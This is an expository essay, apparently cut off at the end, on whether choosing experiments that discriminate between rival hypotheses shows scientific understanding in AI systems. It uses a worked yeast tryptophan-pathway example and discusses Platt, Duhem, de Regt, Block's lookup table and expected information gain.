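# Designing experiments that discriminate between rival hypotheses as a test of AI scientific understanding

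## What it means for an experiment to separate rival hypotheses

A discriminating experiment is one where rival hypotheses, meaning incompatible explanations of the same observations, predict different results. The result therefore gives a reason to drop at least one of them. Philosophers and scientists have valued such experiments since the seventeenth century. In the last two decades, AI systems have begun to choose them too, first robots connected to logic programs and later large language models. This ability looks like a good test of scientific understanding, because choosing the experiment seems to require understanding what each hypothesis implies. An example from yeast genetics is small enough to work through completely.

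### A yeast that cannot make tryptophan

Baker's yeast can make tryptophan, an amino acid that cells need for building proteins, out of simpler compounds. Suppose a mutant strain has lost this ability because it lacks one enzyme (a protein that drives a particular chemical reaction). The pathway has five steps, which Braus (1991), in *Aromatic Amino Acid Biosynthesis in the Yeast Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, describes one by one. The first turns a compound named chorismate into anthranilate. Three middle steps turn anthranilate into indole-glycerol phosphate. The last enzyme, tryptophan synthase, splits indole off that compound and joins it to serine, another amino acid, and the product is tryptophan. Three hypotheses about the mutant are then:

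- H1: it lacks the enzyme that makes anthranilate.
- H2: it lacks one of the middle enzymes.
- H3: it lacks the last enzyme.

An experimenter can add one nutrient to a medium without tryptophan and see whether the strain grows. A cell missing one enzyme can still carry out every later step, so it will grow if given a compound that comes after the missing step, but not one that comes before it. This rule is enough to fill in a table of predictions, with one row per hypothesis and one column per experiment.

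| | Add tryptophan | Add indole | Add anthranilate |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 (first enzyme missing) | growth | growth | growth |
| H2 (a middle enzyme missing) | growth | growth | no growth |
| H3 (last enzyme missing) | growth | no growth | no growth |

Tryptophan, the obvious thing to give a strain that cannot make it, would not separate the hypotheses, because its column has the same entry for all three. Anthranilate is a better test because growth would leave only H1, while no growth would rule H1 out, and indole could then decide between H2 and H3. Anthranilate is also the cheapest. Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, which describes a robot's work on this pathway, lists relative costs of 10 for anthranilate, 53 for tryptophan and 190 for indole. Researchers can measure how much better one test is than another by comparing their expected information gain, the average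 reduction in uncertainty about which rival is true.

Results from real organisms agree with most of the table. *Tryptophan plays an important role in yeast's tolerance to isobutanol* reports that added tryptophan rescued both yeast without the first enzyme and yeast without the last, though the test measured tolerance to an alcohol rather than plain growth. The Fungal Genetics Stock Center, which keeps mutant strains for researchers, has a *Gene* entry on a tryptophan gene of the mould *Aspergillus* that lists some mutants that respond to anthranilate and others that respond only to indole or tryptophan. For the indole column, *Genetic Transformation of a C. trachomatis Ocular Isolate* reports that the bacterium *E. coli*, without any of its tryptophan genes, grew on tryptophan but grew on indole only after the experimenters added working genes for tryptophan synthase.

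The example is a simplified model. H2 groups three enzymes together because no convenient nutrient distinguishes them. According to Metzenberg's *Study of a Biochemical Pathway in Neurospora*, a university teaching exercise on a bread mould with the same pathway, the compounds between them do not cross the cell membrane and are not on sale. One yeast gene, TRP3, codes for a middle enzyme and part of the first one, so a strain without the whole gene would fail on anthranilate and grow on indole, as H2 predicts, but would also lack part of the first enzyme. Indole was also less decisive in the robot's task than it is here. For the strain without the last enzyme, Aberystwyth University gives a solution of four enzymes, the right one and the three middle ones, even though indole was among the nutrients available.

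### Prediction, assay and control

A prediction is what should happen in a particular experiment if a hypothesis is true. The prediction of growth is derived from H2 together with a map of the pathway, because H2 alone implies nothing about indole. The yeast example is a simplified version of the task in *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004), where software derived the predictions. According to *The Robot Scientist Project* (King, Young and colleagues, 2005), the rule is that a mutant grows if and only if some path of reactions leads from the nutrients it receives to tryptophan and two related amino acids.

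An assay is an established laboratory procedure for measuring one thing. In this assay, the robot measured growth with a plate reader, which recorded the concentration of yeast in small wells. King and colleagues put the noise in these growth-or-no-growth readings at about 25 percent, mostly from non-sterile surroundings and contamination between plates. A single "no growth" reading is therefore much weaker evidence than the clean entries in the table suggest.

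A control is a comparison run that guards against misreading the result. Metzenberg's students put the normal strain on every plate beside seven mutants, and one plate has no added nutrient. If a mutant grows on that plate, its growth on the anthranilate plate can't be attributed to anthranilate. If the normal strain fails to grow on the anthranilate plate, something is wrong with the plate. The tryptophan test is a positive control, a run in which the cells should grow if they are alive and lack only tryptophan. H1, H2 and H3 share that assumption, so the test can't discriminate among them, but it is worth running to check the assumption.

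### Agreement that leaves the rivals untouched

Suppose the experimenter favours H2, adds tryptophan and sees growth. The result agrees with H2. It agrees just as well with H1 and H3. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, makes the point exact. For a result E,

P(H2 | E) / P(H3 | E) = [P(E | H2) / P(E | H3)] × [P(H2) / P(H3)]

The ratio on the far right compares the probabilities of the two hypotheses before the result (the priors), and the left side compares their probabilities after it (the posteriors). The result affects the odds only through the middle factor, which equals 1 when the result is equally probable under both hypotheses. Repeating the tryptophan test, even a thousand times, would therefore leave the odds between H2 and H3 unchanged.

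A more precise measurement does not help to separate hypotheses that predict the same value. In *Strong Inference*, the biophysicist John Platt (1964) points out that Bohr's theory of the atom and Schrödinger's predict exactly the same value for the Rydberg constant, which sets the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. A measurement that matches one theory's prediction to five decimal places matches the other's equally well.

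Even a long run of successful predictions does not separate rival hypotheses if the rival could explain the same results. Adam, a later robot from the Aberystwyth group, hypothesised that a yeast gene codes for a glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine. Its model predicted that 11 nutrients would affect the growth of a strain without the gene differently from that of normal yeast, and all 11 did. Aberystwyth University's *Supporting Online Material* nevertheless classes the conclusion as a likely error. Good evidence from other laboratories indicates that the gene helps regulate a protein that controls other enzymes, and the loss of that control may be enough to explain the growth results, though the gene could do both jobs. Adam's model of metabolism contained no control mechanisms, so it could not represent the rival hypothesis, and none of the 11 tests could have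 been chosen to exclude it.

### Crucial experiments and strong inference

The idea of an experiment that forces a choice between rival hypotheses goes back to Francis Bacon's *New Organon* of 1620. Bacon called such cases "Instances of the Fingerpost", after the signposts that stand where roads part. One of them tests whether a body has weight by its own nature or because the earth attracts it. Bacon proposed setting two clocks to the same rate, one driven by falling lead weights and the other by a spring, and then moving the weight-driven clock to the top of a tall steeple. That clock should run slower there if the earth's attraction causes weight and fades with distance, but it should still keep time with the spring-driven clock if weight is inherent.

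Platt turned this into a routine, "strong inference", for scientists to apply to every problem:

1. Devise alternative hypotheses.
2. Devise a crucial experiment whose possible outcomes will each exclude, as nearly as possible, one or more of them.
3. Carry it out so as to get a clean result.
4. Start again with refined versions of whatever remains.

Chemists tested rival hypotheses about benzene, a ring of six carbon atoms, by counting compounds. There should be five compounds with two substituents attached if the bonds around the ring alternate between two types, but only three if the bonds are all equivalent. Chemists found three. Because the hypotheses predicted different counts, no fine measurement was needed to separate them.

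Platt got the idea that scientists should consider several hypotheses from the geologist T. C. Chamberlin, who warned in the 1890s that a scientist with only one explanation grows attached to it, as a parent does to a child, and starts forcing the facts to fit. Platt's test for any experiment is to ask, "what hypothesis does your experiment disprove?" The tryptophan test disproves none of the three hypotheses.

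The article also credits the routine for the rapid progress of molecular biology and high-energy physics, but this claim is weaker. Platt offers well-chosen success stories and does not compare them with laboratories that followed the routine and made no progress. Later critics objected to his idealised picture of the two fields and to the history and philosophy behind it. The logic of the four steps does not depend on the historical claim.

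### Duhem's objection

The French physicist Pierre Duhem (1861–1916) raised a more serious difficulty before Platt's article. He argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. A hypothesis H implies the predicted result O only when combined with a set of auxiliary assumptions A. If O does not appear, then H or at least one of the assumptions in A must be false, but logic alone cannot determine which.

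The yeast table relies on many such assumptions. If the experimenter adds anthranilate and nothing grows, the table rules out H1. But FGSC's *Gene* entry on the tryptophan mutants of *Neurospora* warns that high concentrations of anthranilate are toxic. It also says that 0.01 milligrams per millilitre of a precursor such as anthranilate is enough, while some mutants need 0.1 or 0.2 of tryptophan. An experimenter who used the tryptophan dose for anthranilate would be giving the cells ten or twenty times what they need, and could kill a strain for which H1 is true. The indole result can also be misread, because tryptophan synthase both splits off indole and joins it to serine. A mutation that disabled only the splitting would leave a strain with a defective last enzyme that still grows on indole.

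An experimenter who varies a few factors and holds others constant assumes that everything else is irrelevant. Some of these assumptions are so ordinary that nobody writes them down. In *The Use of AI-Robotic Systems for Scientific Discovery*, Gower, Korovin and colleagues (2024) give the example of using different glass flasks of the same brand, model and age. They argue that programming a robot makes people state more of these assumptions than they otherwise would.

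The usual reply to Duhem is to test the assumptions separately. The experimenter can check whether the anthranilate was toxic by giving the mutant anthranilate and tryptophan together. If the mutant still fails to grow, though tryptophan alone rescues it, the dose is toxic. The experimenter can check whether anthranilate gets into the cells by feeding it to a strain already known to lack the first enzyme. Another option is to run a second experiment that rests on different assumptions, such as the crossfeeding test Metzenberg describes. A mutant tends to accumulate the compound that its missing enzyme would have used, and often leaks it into the medium. If the used medium of the unknown strain allows a strain known to lack the first enzyme to grow, then the unknown strain is making anthranilate or something later in the pathway. That result counts against H1, and the experimenter doesn't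 have to add any anthranilate to get it.

Platt saw the same habit on the blackboards of Francis Crick and Sydney Brenner's laboratory in Cambridge. Each new result was followed by two or three alternative explanations, or a list headed "What he did wrong", and then by controls that could rule some of these out. In effect, a possible mistake becomes another row in the prediction table. For example, "H1, with a toxic dose" predicts no growth on anthranilate plus tryptophan, while H2 predicts growth.

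This does not refute Duhem, since every check brings assumptions of its own. What it can do is push the doubt onto assumptions that have much better support than the hypotheses in dispute, and deciding when that point has come is a matter of judgement. (Elimination has another gap, which no control closes: the true explanation may be missing from the set.)

### Language-model agents

Many of the AI systems that now propose experiments are language-model agents. A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to produce more text. To turn it into an agent, developers give the model a goal and a list of tools and run it in a loop. The model writes a next step, such as a command to search a database, run code or order a laboratory procedure. Other software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the following step.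 Coscientist, an early example built around OpenAI's GPT-4, designed, planned and carried out chemistry experiments. Gower and colleagues argue that a model's tendency to make things up does little harm while it is generating hypotheses, because experiment will test them. That is true only if the experiment could have produced evidence against the hypothesis. An agent that made up H2 and then ran the tryptophan test would see its prediction succeed but would have no new reason to believe H2.

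An agent that proposed anthranilate would have made the better choice, perhaps by working out all three rows of the table. Or it may have recalled that people usually feed anthranilate to tryptophan mutants, since Metzenberg's exercise is a student handout and these models' training text probably includes many like it. The proposal would be the same either way. How strongly, then, does proposing an experiment that separates rival hypotheses suggest that an AI system understands the science, and what else would an observer need to see to rule out that it had merely reproduced a familiar design?

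## Why choosing such experiments might show understanding

Anyone who picks indole to separate H2 from H3, because only a strain that still has the last enzyme can use it, has worked out what both hypotheses imply before there is any growth to look at. That is why choosing an experiment looks like a sign of understanding. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. With only the hypotheses and some background knowledge to go on, a system can reliably choose discriminating experiments only by working out what each hypothesis implies in a case it has not observed.
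2. Working out what a theory implies in such cases is a central part of understanding the theory.
3. The system had no easier route to the same choices.
4. So its reliable good choices are evidence that it understands the hypotheses.

According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), any machine that is to invent experiments "must first derive an observable difference among the competing hypotheses". *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes some failures consistent with this, from four attempts to have language models do machine-learning research on their own. When the system turned a hypothesis into a plan, it did not know the field well enough to predict outputs or spot likely failures, and it also planned badly. For a task with continuous controls, it chose a comparison model that takes discrete inputs.

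The argument depends on the assumption that the system had no easier way to choose a discriminating experiment. A system that picked one of the three yeast nutrients at random would choose a discriminating one two times out of three, since anthranilate and indole both separate some of the hypotheses. It would succeed on ten problems in a row with the same odds less than 2 percent of the time, which is why the argument requires reliable choices. But reliability doesn't rule out every shortcut. Anthranilate is also the cheapest of the three nutrients, so a system that always bought the cheapest would always get this problem right, even if it knew nothing about enzymes.

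### Understanding as a skill

Carl Hempel, who shaped the modern philosophy of explanation, held that understanding was a psychological by-product of science and not a subject for philosophy. Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks revived the subject by treating understanding as a skill that an observer can check. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues summarise their theory in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022). Scientists can understand a phenomenon if there is an intelligible theory of it. A theory is intelligible to scientists, in a given context, if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. A geneticist meets this standard if she can see, without calculating a growth rate, that indole will not help a strain that lacks the last enzyme.

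*Scientific understanding* (De Regt, 2015) equates understanding a phenomenon with skill in using a theory to predict how a system will behave, which makes the second step of the argument true almost by definition. *Towards Ideal Understanding* (Hubert and Malfatti, 2023) argues that novel predictions are not a reasonable condition for ideal understanding. If that is right, a scientist could understand a theory perfectly and predict nothing new from it. The argument from experiment choice can survive this objection because it infers understanding from success and does not claim that everyone who understands must succeed, but a system's failures would be harder to interpret.

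De Regt's account also suits rival hypotheses because it makes intelligibility, rather than truth, the crucial condition for understanding. Rivals are incompatible, so at least two of the three yeast hypotheses are false, and a good chooser has to reason well about the false ones too. That reasoning would be hard to describe with an account on which people can understand only true theories. However, a review of de Regt's book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* objects that just-so stories, explanations made up to fit the facts, appear to meet his criteria. Experiment choice gives some protection against such stories, since one that can accommodate any result makes no definite prediction, which leaves its row of the prediction table empty.

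A good choice of experiment is at most evidence that the system understands the hypotheses, not yet that it understands why this yeast fails to make tryptophan. De Regt's full criterion for understanding a phenomenon requires an explanation that fits the observations, and before the experiment nobody knows which rival hypothesis will fit.

The phrase "without exact calculation" is hard to apply to machines. De Regt and Dieks were distinguishing a physicist who has a feel for a theory from one who can only work through its equations. But a language model does arithmetic on large arrays of numbers whatever it writes, and the 2004 robot scientist's software got its predictions from a fixed rule. *Technological Understanding* (De Jong and De Haro, 2025) mentions a broader definition by the philosopher Boon, in which intelligibility can also mean the ability to use a theory in reasoning to solve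 relevant problems. This definition is easier to apply to a computer, and choosing an experiment is clearly a relevant problem.

### Tests proposed for machines

Krenn and colleagues, most of them chemists and physicists, begin with an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every experiment. Scientists would not be satisfied with it, they argue, because they would still want to grasp how the predictions come about. A machine that merely discovered the best battery material would leave them unsatisfied too, unless chemists could use the principles behind it elsewhere. They therefore propose two conditions, either of which would be enough to say that an AI system has gained scientific understanding:

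- The system can recognise qualitatively characteristic consequences of a theory without exact computation, and use them in a new context.
- The system can transfer its understanding to a human expert.

Reliable experiment choice comes close to meeting the condition about new contexts, provided the problems really are new to the system. It doesn't show whether the system can teach. To test that, Krenn and colleagues propose that a teacher, who may be a machine, explain a theory and its consequences to a human student. A referee then questions both separately. If the referee can't tell the quality of their explanations apart in a variety of contexts, the teacher has understanding. As of 2022, they had found no example, in the literature or from the dozens of scientists they surveyed, of a computer acquiring new scientific understanding by itself.

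*Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, including de Regt, 2024) finds three faults in this test. A good teacher will fail it if the student is a bad learner. A teacher and student who are equally wrong will pass it, because their explanations are indistinguishable. And the result depends on the referee, since nobody has fixed which contexts count or what makes an explanation good. The paper proposes dropping the referee, examining the student before and after the lessons with different questions on the same material, and examining the teacher separately.

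They also propose a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, which would give people and machines a score for their degree of understanding. It has three kinds of question:

- What-questions ask for information. An example from the yeast pathway would be which enzyme joins indole to serine.
- Why-questions ask for an explanation, often of a contrast: why does this mutant grow on indole and not on anthranilate?
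- W-questions ask what would happen, or would have happened, if something were different. What would happen if someone fed indole to a strain without the last enzyme?

For Barman and colleagues, w-questions test the most advanced level of understanding, because answering them takes a good explanation and a sense of where it applies. Each cell in a prediction table answers a w-question. The yeast table has nine cells, and an examiner could ask all nine questions. But none of the three kinds of question requires the system to propose an experiment. To choose one, the system has to find, without a prompt from the examiner, a w-question whose answer differs between the rival hypotheses. The benchmark was still a project in November 2025, when Middlebrooks, in *Does AI understand what it produces?*, described de Regt as extending his approach to test understanding in machines.

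### Block's lookup table

All these tests judge a system by what it does. The philosopher Ned Block argued against judging intelligence this way in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagines a machine that converses by typed messages for up to an hour. The number of conversations people can type in an hour is enormous but finite, so programmers could, in principle, list every one in which one party's remarks are sensible, perhaps by imagining how a particular person would reply. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each new message, it searches again using the whole conversation so far. The machine would answer sensibly whatever anyone typed, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers came up with all its clever remarks.

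Block compares a machine that looks up its responses to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. The man plays brilliantly on both boards, but this is no evidence that he is any good at chess. Block claims that at least one way of producing the right behaviour, looking it up, does not count as intelligence. He doesn't require an intelligent machine to work like a person. He accepts that Martians with quite different minds could be intelligent, and so could a machine whose builders gave it general mechanisms for learning and solving problems.

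A lookup table for the yeast example would be tiny. Three hypotheses can form only four sets of two or more rivals, so four stored answers would cover every case:

| Rivals still in play | Stored answer |
|---|---|
| H1, H2, H3 | anthranilate |
| H1, H2 | anthranilate |
| H1, H3 | anthranilate |
| H2, H3 | indole |

A program that stored these four lines would always choose perfectly without representing an enzyme at all. With 100 possible hypotheses, there are about 10³⁰ sets, too many for anyone to store an answer for each. Block faces the same problem with conversation, where a rough estimate gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his machine needs only to be logically possible, because he is arguing against defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly. Feasibility matters a great deal, however, when we want evidence about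 a real system, and a large and varied set of problems makes pure lookup not credible as an explanation.

Instead of storing every answer, a system without understanding can pick up a regularity that happens to go with the right ones. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) gives the example of BERT, an early language model that came close to human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments. One research group noticed that certain words in the answer options, such as "not", helped to predict which was correct. When they altered the questions to remove these clues, BERT's score fell to roughly what guessing would give. Buying the cheapest nutrient is a similar shortcut, and it takes even less memory than the four-line table.

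### Whether good performance is all there is

In *Do Zombies Understand?*, Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024) defend a strong version of the functional side of the dispute, defining functional understanding of a task as performing it at least as well as a human expert. They imagine a chatbot that excels at every possible language test, apparently without any conscious experience. They argue that the chatbot could not be relying on a lookup table, which would fail somewhere because its memory is finite and the number of meaningful texts is infinite, or on a shortcut, which by definition also fails somewhere. *Behaviorism and psychologism* similarly uses Block's own example against him, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows its lack of intelligence.

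Barman and colleagues defend a more practical version. Teachers find out whether a student understands mechanics by setting an exam, not by inspecting the student's brain. Barman's group sees no reason why understanding should depend on one particular mechanism, and therefore no reason to dismiss a language model because it "guesses the next word".

At least two views of understanding require more than performance. The first requires consciousness. By Goldstein and Stanovsky's second definition, a system understands a task only if it performs like an expert and also has subjective experience. No choice of experiment could show whether a system has such experience. The second view requires the right kind of inner model. In Mitchell and Krakauer's account of human understanding, people have concepts, which are compact mental models of causes, while a system trained only on text may have statistical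 associations instead. They say concepts allow people to generalise, reason about what would have happened otherwise, explain things to others, and intervene in the world to test hypotheses. Experiment choice is relevant to this view because it uses two of these abilities.

In the survey they cite, 480 language researchers were asked in 2022 whether a model trained only on text could ever, in principle, understand language in some non-trivial sense, and they split 51 percent to 49. Models have improved enormously since, but better performance alone can't settle a disagreement about whether performance is enough for understanding. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) write that language models do not "understand" concepts as humans do, but they also describe AI systems that can propose experiments to discriminate among models "at scale", and evidently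 see no conflict between the two claims.

In practice, the functional view is closer to Block's than it looks. Goldstein and Stanovsky's argument against the lookup table works only for a system that passes every possible test, and an examiner with fifty hypothesis sets can't rule out a table that contains all fifty answers. Both sides therefore have reason to ask how a system got its answers, Block because he thinks the process matters in itself, and the functionalist because the process affects how the system will do on new sets.

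One small network shows why the choice of experiment matters. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a study of a model learning modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. The model first memorised the sums, then acquired a general method and discarded what it had memorised. Sums from the training set would not have distinguished these stages, since the model could get them right in both. New sums might have, because the model would not have memorised their answers. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table up to 12 × 12, which has no answer for 13 × 12. The alternative is to examine the model's internal workings. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) starts by assuming that a language model is a sophisticated version of Block's machine, and concludes that rejecting this assumption depends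 on studying how models learn and what mechanisms they contain.

### Compared with exams, predictions and explanations

An exam in biochemistry is easy to set and mark, but it gives the most help to a system with a vast memory. Mitchell and Krakauer warn that a test can be a good guide to wider ability in people but a poor one in language models, because interpreting the result relies on assumptions about human minds. One such assumption is that the person taking the test can't have read every textbook. Barman and colleagues therefore advise examiners to keep the answers off the internet. A question that asks for an experiment can have the same problem if the literature already contains the design.

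Predicting results is closer to the skill in question, but Krenn and colleagues' oracle would be of little use for choosing a discriminating experiment. It would correctly predict that this strain will not grow on anthranilate, which is one fact about the real strain. To choose the experiment, a system needs to know what would happen under each of H1, H2 and H3, and most of those cases will never occur. The main thing experiment choice adds to prediction is the need to keep several incompatible accounts apart and reason from each as if it were true.

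A program can mechanically choose an experiment that discriminates between hypotheses once people have given it the hypotheses, the possible experiments and a rule for deriving results, as they did for the robot scientist Adam. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* distinguishes between selecting an experiment from a list and inventing one, which also requires the system to come up with the intervention and the measurement. In a selection task, much of the understanding may belong to the people who wrote the rule, just as Block argued that his imagined machine's intelligence belonged to its programmers.

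A good explanation lays out reasons, unlike the single word "anthranilate", but somebody has to judge it, and people are easy to impress. Block recalls a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. Its inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, have the same worry about current systems, whose fluency gives an impression of professional authority. A choice of experiment is harder to fake with eloquence, because once there is a prediction table, anyone can check whether the entries in the chosen column differ.

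Choosing a discriminating experiment leaves much of scientific reasoning untested. The system may have received its hypotheses from someone else, and it may do nothing sensible with the result. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports agents that routinely ignored evidence they had gathered. A system may also predict correctly what each hypothesis implies for an experiment that nobody could carry out. Collins and colleagues asked a panel of language models whether existing gravitational-wave detectors could pick up a wave of an unusual, symmetrical "breathing" shape. Most of the answers were bland, and some contained bizarre suggestions. The researchers thought the models lacked the outlook that comes from working with the experiment, such as knowing that nobody can turn a large detector to face another way. A prediction table would not reveal that they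 lacked this knowledge unless somebody had thought to include the assumption about turning the detector.

### Evidence and proof

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* distinguishes between taking a pass on a behavioural test as evidence of thought and taking it as logically sufficient for thought. Block's machine is an objection to the claim of sufficiency, but the argument from experiment choice claims only that a pass is evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly blur this distinction by reporting a benchmark score as if it were the capability itself.

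The strength of the evidence depends on how much more probable the choices are with understanding than without it, the same kind of ratio that Bayes' rule applies to H2 and H3. Suppose a system that understands the hypotheses would choose a discriminating experiment 95 percent of the time. Ten good choices out of ten are then about 35 times more probable for that system than for one that picks among the three nutrients at random. But on problems like the original, ten good choices are slightly more probable for a system that always buys the cheapest nutrient, because that rule selects a discriminating experiment every time.

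An examiner can improve the test by changing the problem so that earlier work has already ruled out H1. Neither remaining hypothesis then predicts growth on anthranilate, and only indole, the most expensive nutrient, can distinguish them. A system that works out the predictions will switch to indole, while one that chooses by price or merely remembers that people feed anthranilate to such mutants will stay with anthranilate. One good choice here is stronger evidence of understanding than ten on the original problem, although the four-line lookup table would pass this test too.

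A bad choice doesn't prove that a system lacks understanding. De Regt's criterion for intelligibility is sufficient but not necessary, so a system could fail it and still understand the theory in some other way. The marking can also be wrong. For example, a system that asks for tryptophan would lose the mark, even if it were only running the positive control first, as a careful geneticist would.

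## Measuring how much an experiment can tell

Anthranilate and indole both discriminate among the three yeast hypotheses, so an examiner who only checks whether the hypotheses predict different results would give both equal credit. Statisticians compare such experiments by their expected information gain, a measure that Lindley introduced in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), building on Claude Shannon's theory of communication. The calculation for the yeast example is short enough to do by hand, which makes it easy to see which parts depend on biology and which are only arithmetic.

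### Entropy and expected information gain

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about which of several possibilities is true. If each hypothesis Hᵢ has probability pᵢ, the entropy is

S = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses and log₂ pᵢ is the power of 2 that equals pᵢ (so log₂ 1/4 is −2). The unit is the bit. Two equally probable hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, four have 2 bits, and certainty has 0.

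Suppose the experimenter gives H1 a prior of 1/2 and H2 and H3 priors of 1/4 each. The entropy before any experiment is then 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.5 bits.

The expected information gain of an experiment e is the average amount by which its result will lower this figure. Two formulas give the same answer, and Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, set them side by side. In slightly different notation, they are:

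EIG(e) = S(H) − Σ P(y | e) × S(H | y, e)

EIG(e) = S(Y | e) − Σ P(Hᵢ) × S(Y | Hᵢ, e)

In the first formula, S(H) is the entropy of the priors, y is a possible result, P(y | e) is the probability of that result averaged over the hypotheses, and S(H | y, e) is the entropy of the posteriors after that result. The sum runs over all results. In the second, S(Y | e) is the entropy of the result, which measures how unsure the experimenter is about what will happen. P(Hᵢ) is the prior of hypothesis Hᵢ, and S(Y | Hᵢ, e) is how unsure the experimenter would still be about the result if Hᵢ were known to be true. The sum runs over the hypotheses.

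The second formula is often quicker to use and is also a good guide to intuition. An experiment is most informative when its result is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict for anyone who knew which hypothesis was true. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) point out in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* that nobody would need to run an experiment whose outcome they could already predict exactly. But unpredictability isn't enough. The result of a coin toss has a full bit of entropy but gives a geneticist no information about which hypothesis is true, because the toss is equally unpredictable under all of them.

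### The three nutrients

All three hypotheses predict growth in the tryptophan experiment, so growth is certain and leaves their probabilities unchanged. The gain is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 bits.

For indole, H1 and H2 predict growth, so growth has a probability of 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Growth would rule out H3 and leave H1 at 2/3 and H2 at 1/3, with an entropy of 0.92 bits. No growth would leave only H3, with an entropy of 0. The average entropy afterwards is 3/4 × 0.92 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.69 bits, so the gain is 1.5 − 0.69 = 0.81 bits.

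*Anthranilate.* Only H1 predicts growth, which has a probability of 1/2. Growth would establish H1 and leave an entropy of 0. No growth would leave H2 and H3 equally probable, with an entropy of 1 bit. The average entropy after the experiment is 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 bits, so the gain is 1 bit.

Suppose that the plate reader is wrong 10 percent of the time, whether or not there is growth. Even someone who knew the right hypothesis would then be unsure of the reading, with the 0.47 bits of entropy of a 90–10 split. The second formula subtracts this from the entropy of the reading. For anthranilate the reading is still an even split, so the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. For indole, the probability of a growth reading is 3/4 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.1 = 0.7, the entropy of a 70–30 split is 0.88 bits, and the gain is 0.88 − 0.47 = 0.41 bits. The gain for tryptophan stays at 0, because all the uncertainty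 in its reading comes from the plate reader.

| | Tryptophan | Indole | Anthranilate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of growth | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Gain with perfect readings (bits) | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Gain with 10% wrong readings | 0 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Gain with 25% wrong readings | 0 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The 25 percent row is close to the noise level that King and colleagues found in the real robot's readings. At that level, even the best nutrient gives less than a fifth of a bit per reading, so removing 1.5 bits of uncertainty would take at least eight readings.

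These figures are averages, and a single result can leave the experimenter less certain than before. Suppose H1 starts with a probability of 90 percent and H2 and H3 with 5 percent each, which gives an entropy of 0.57 bits. If the strain then fails to grow on anthranilate, that rules out H1 and leaves H2 and H3 equally likely, so the entropy rises to 1 bit, even though most scientists would call the result instructive.

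### Adding the price

The gain in bits ignores what an experiment costs. With perfect readings and Aberystwyth University's relative prices, an experimenter who stops as soon as one hypothesis is left can use the nutrients in either order:

- Anthranilate first costs 10. Half the time the strain grows and the work is over. The other half, the experimenter has to buy indole to decide between H2 and H3. The average cost is 10 + 1/2 × 190 = 105.
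- Indole first costs 190. A quarter of the time the strain fails to grow, and only H3 is left. Otherwise the experimenter needs anthranilate to decide between H1 and H2. The average cost is 190 + 3/4 × 10 = 197.5.

Here the more informative test also costs less, but with other priors it can cost more. If H3 had the prior of 1/2 and H1 only 1/4, the indole test would gain 1 bit and the anthranilate test 0.81. Starting with anthranilate would still have the lower average cost, 152.5 compared with 195. H3 would have to be more than 19 times as probable as H1 for starting with indole to cost less on average. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (2025) describes a common shortcut: divide each test's gain by its cost and pick the test with the highest ratio. With the original priors, this gives anthranilate 0.1 bits per unit of cost and indole about 0.004.

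When readings can be wrong, no number of them can make the answer certain, so the experimenter also has to decide how much confidence is enough. With a 10 percent error rate, one growth reading on anthranilate raises the probability of H1 from 50 to 90 percent, and a second raises it to about 99. The second figure assumes the errors are independent, which they wouldn't be if both plates came from the same contaminated batch.

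### Criteria made for telling models apart

Growth or no growth is an unusually simple result. Chemists often have rival mechanisms for a reaction, each with an equation that predicts a number, such as the rate at a given temperature. In 1965 Hunter and Reiner proposed measuring under the conditions where these predictions differ most. Olofsson, Hebing and colleagues (2018), in *GPdoemd*, call this possibly the earliest criterion of its kind and say its simplicity has kept it popular.

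The obvious weakness is that a wide gap between two predictions means little if either prediction is very uncertain. Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, therefore went back to entropy and set out to choose the next experiment by its expected effect on the probabilities of the models. The exact calculation involved a difficult integral, so they maximised an upper bound on the gain instead:

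D = Σ pᵢ pⱼ [I(i, j) + I(j, i)]

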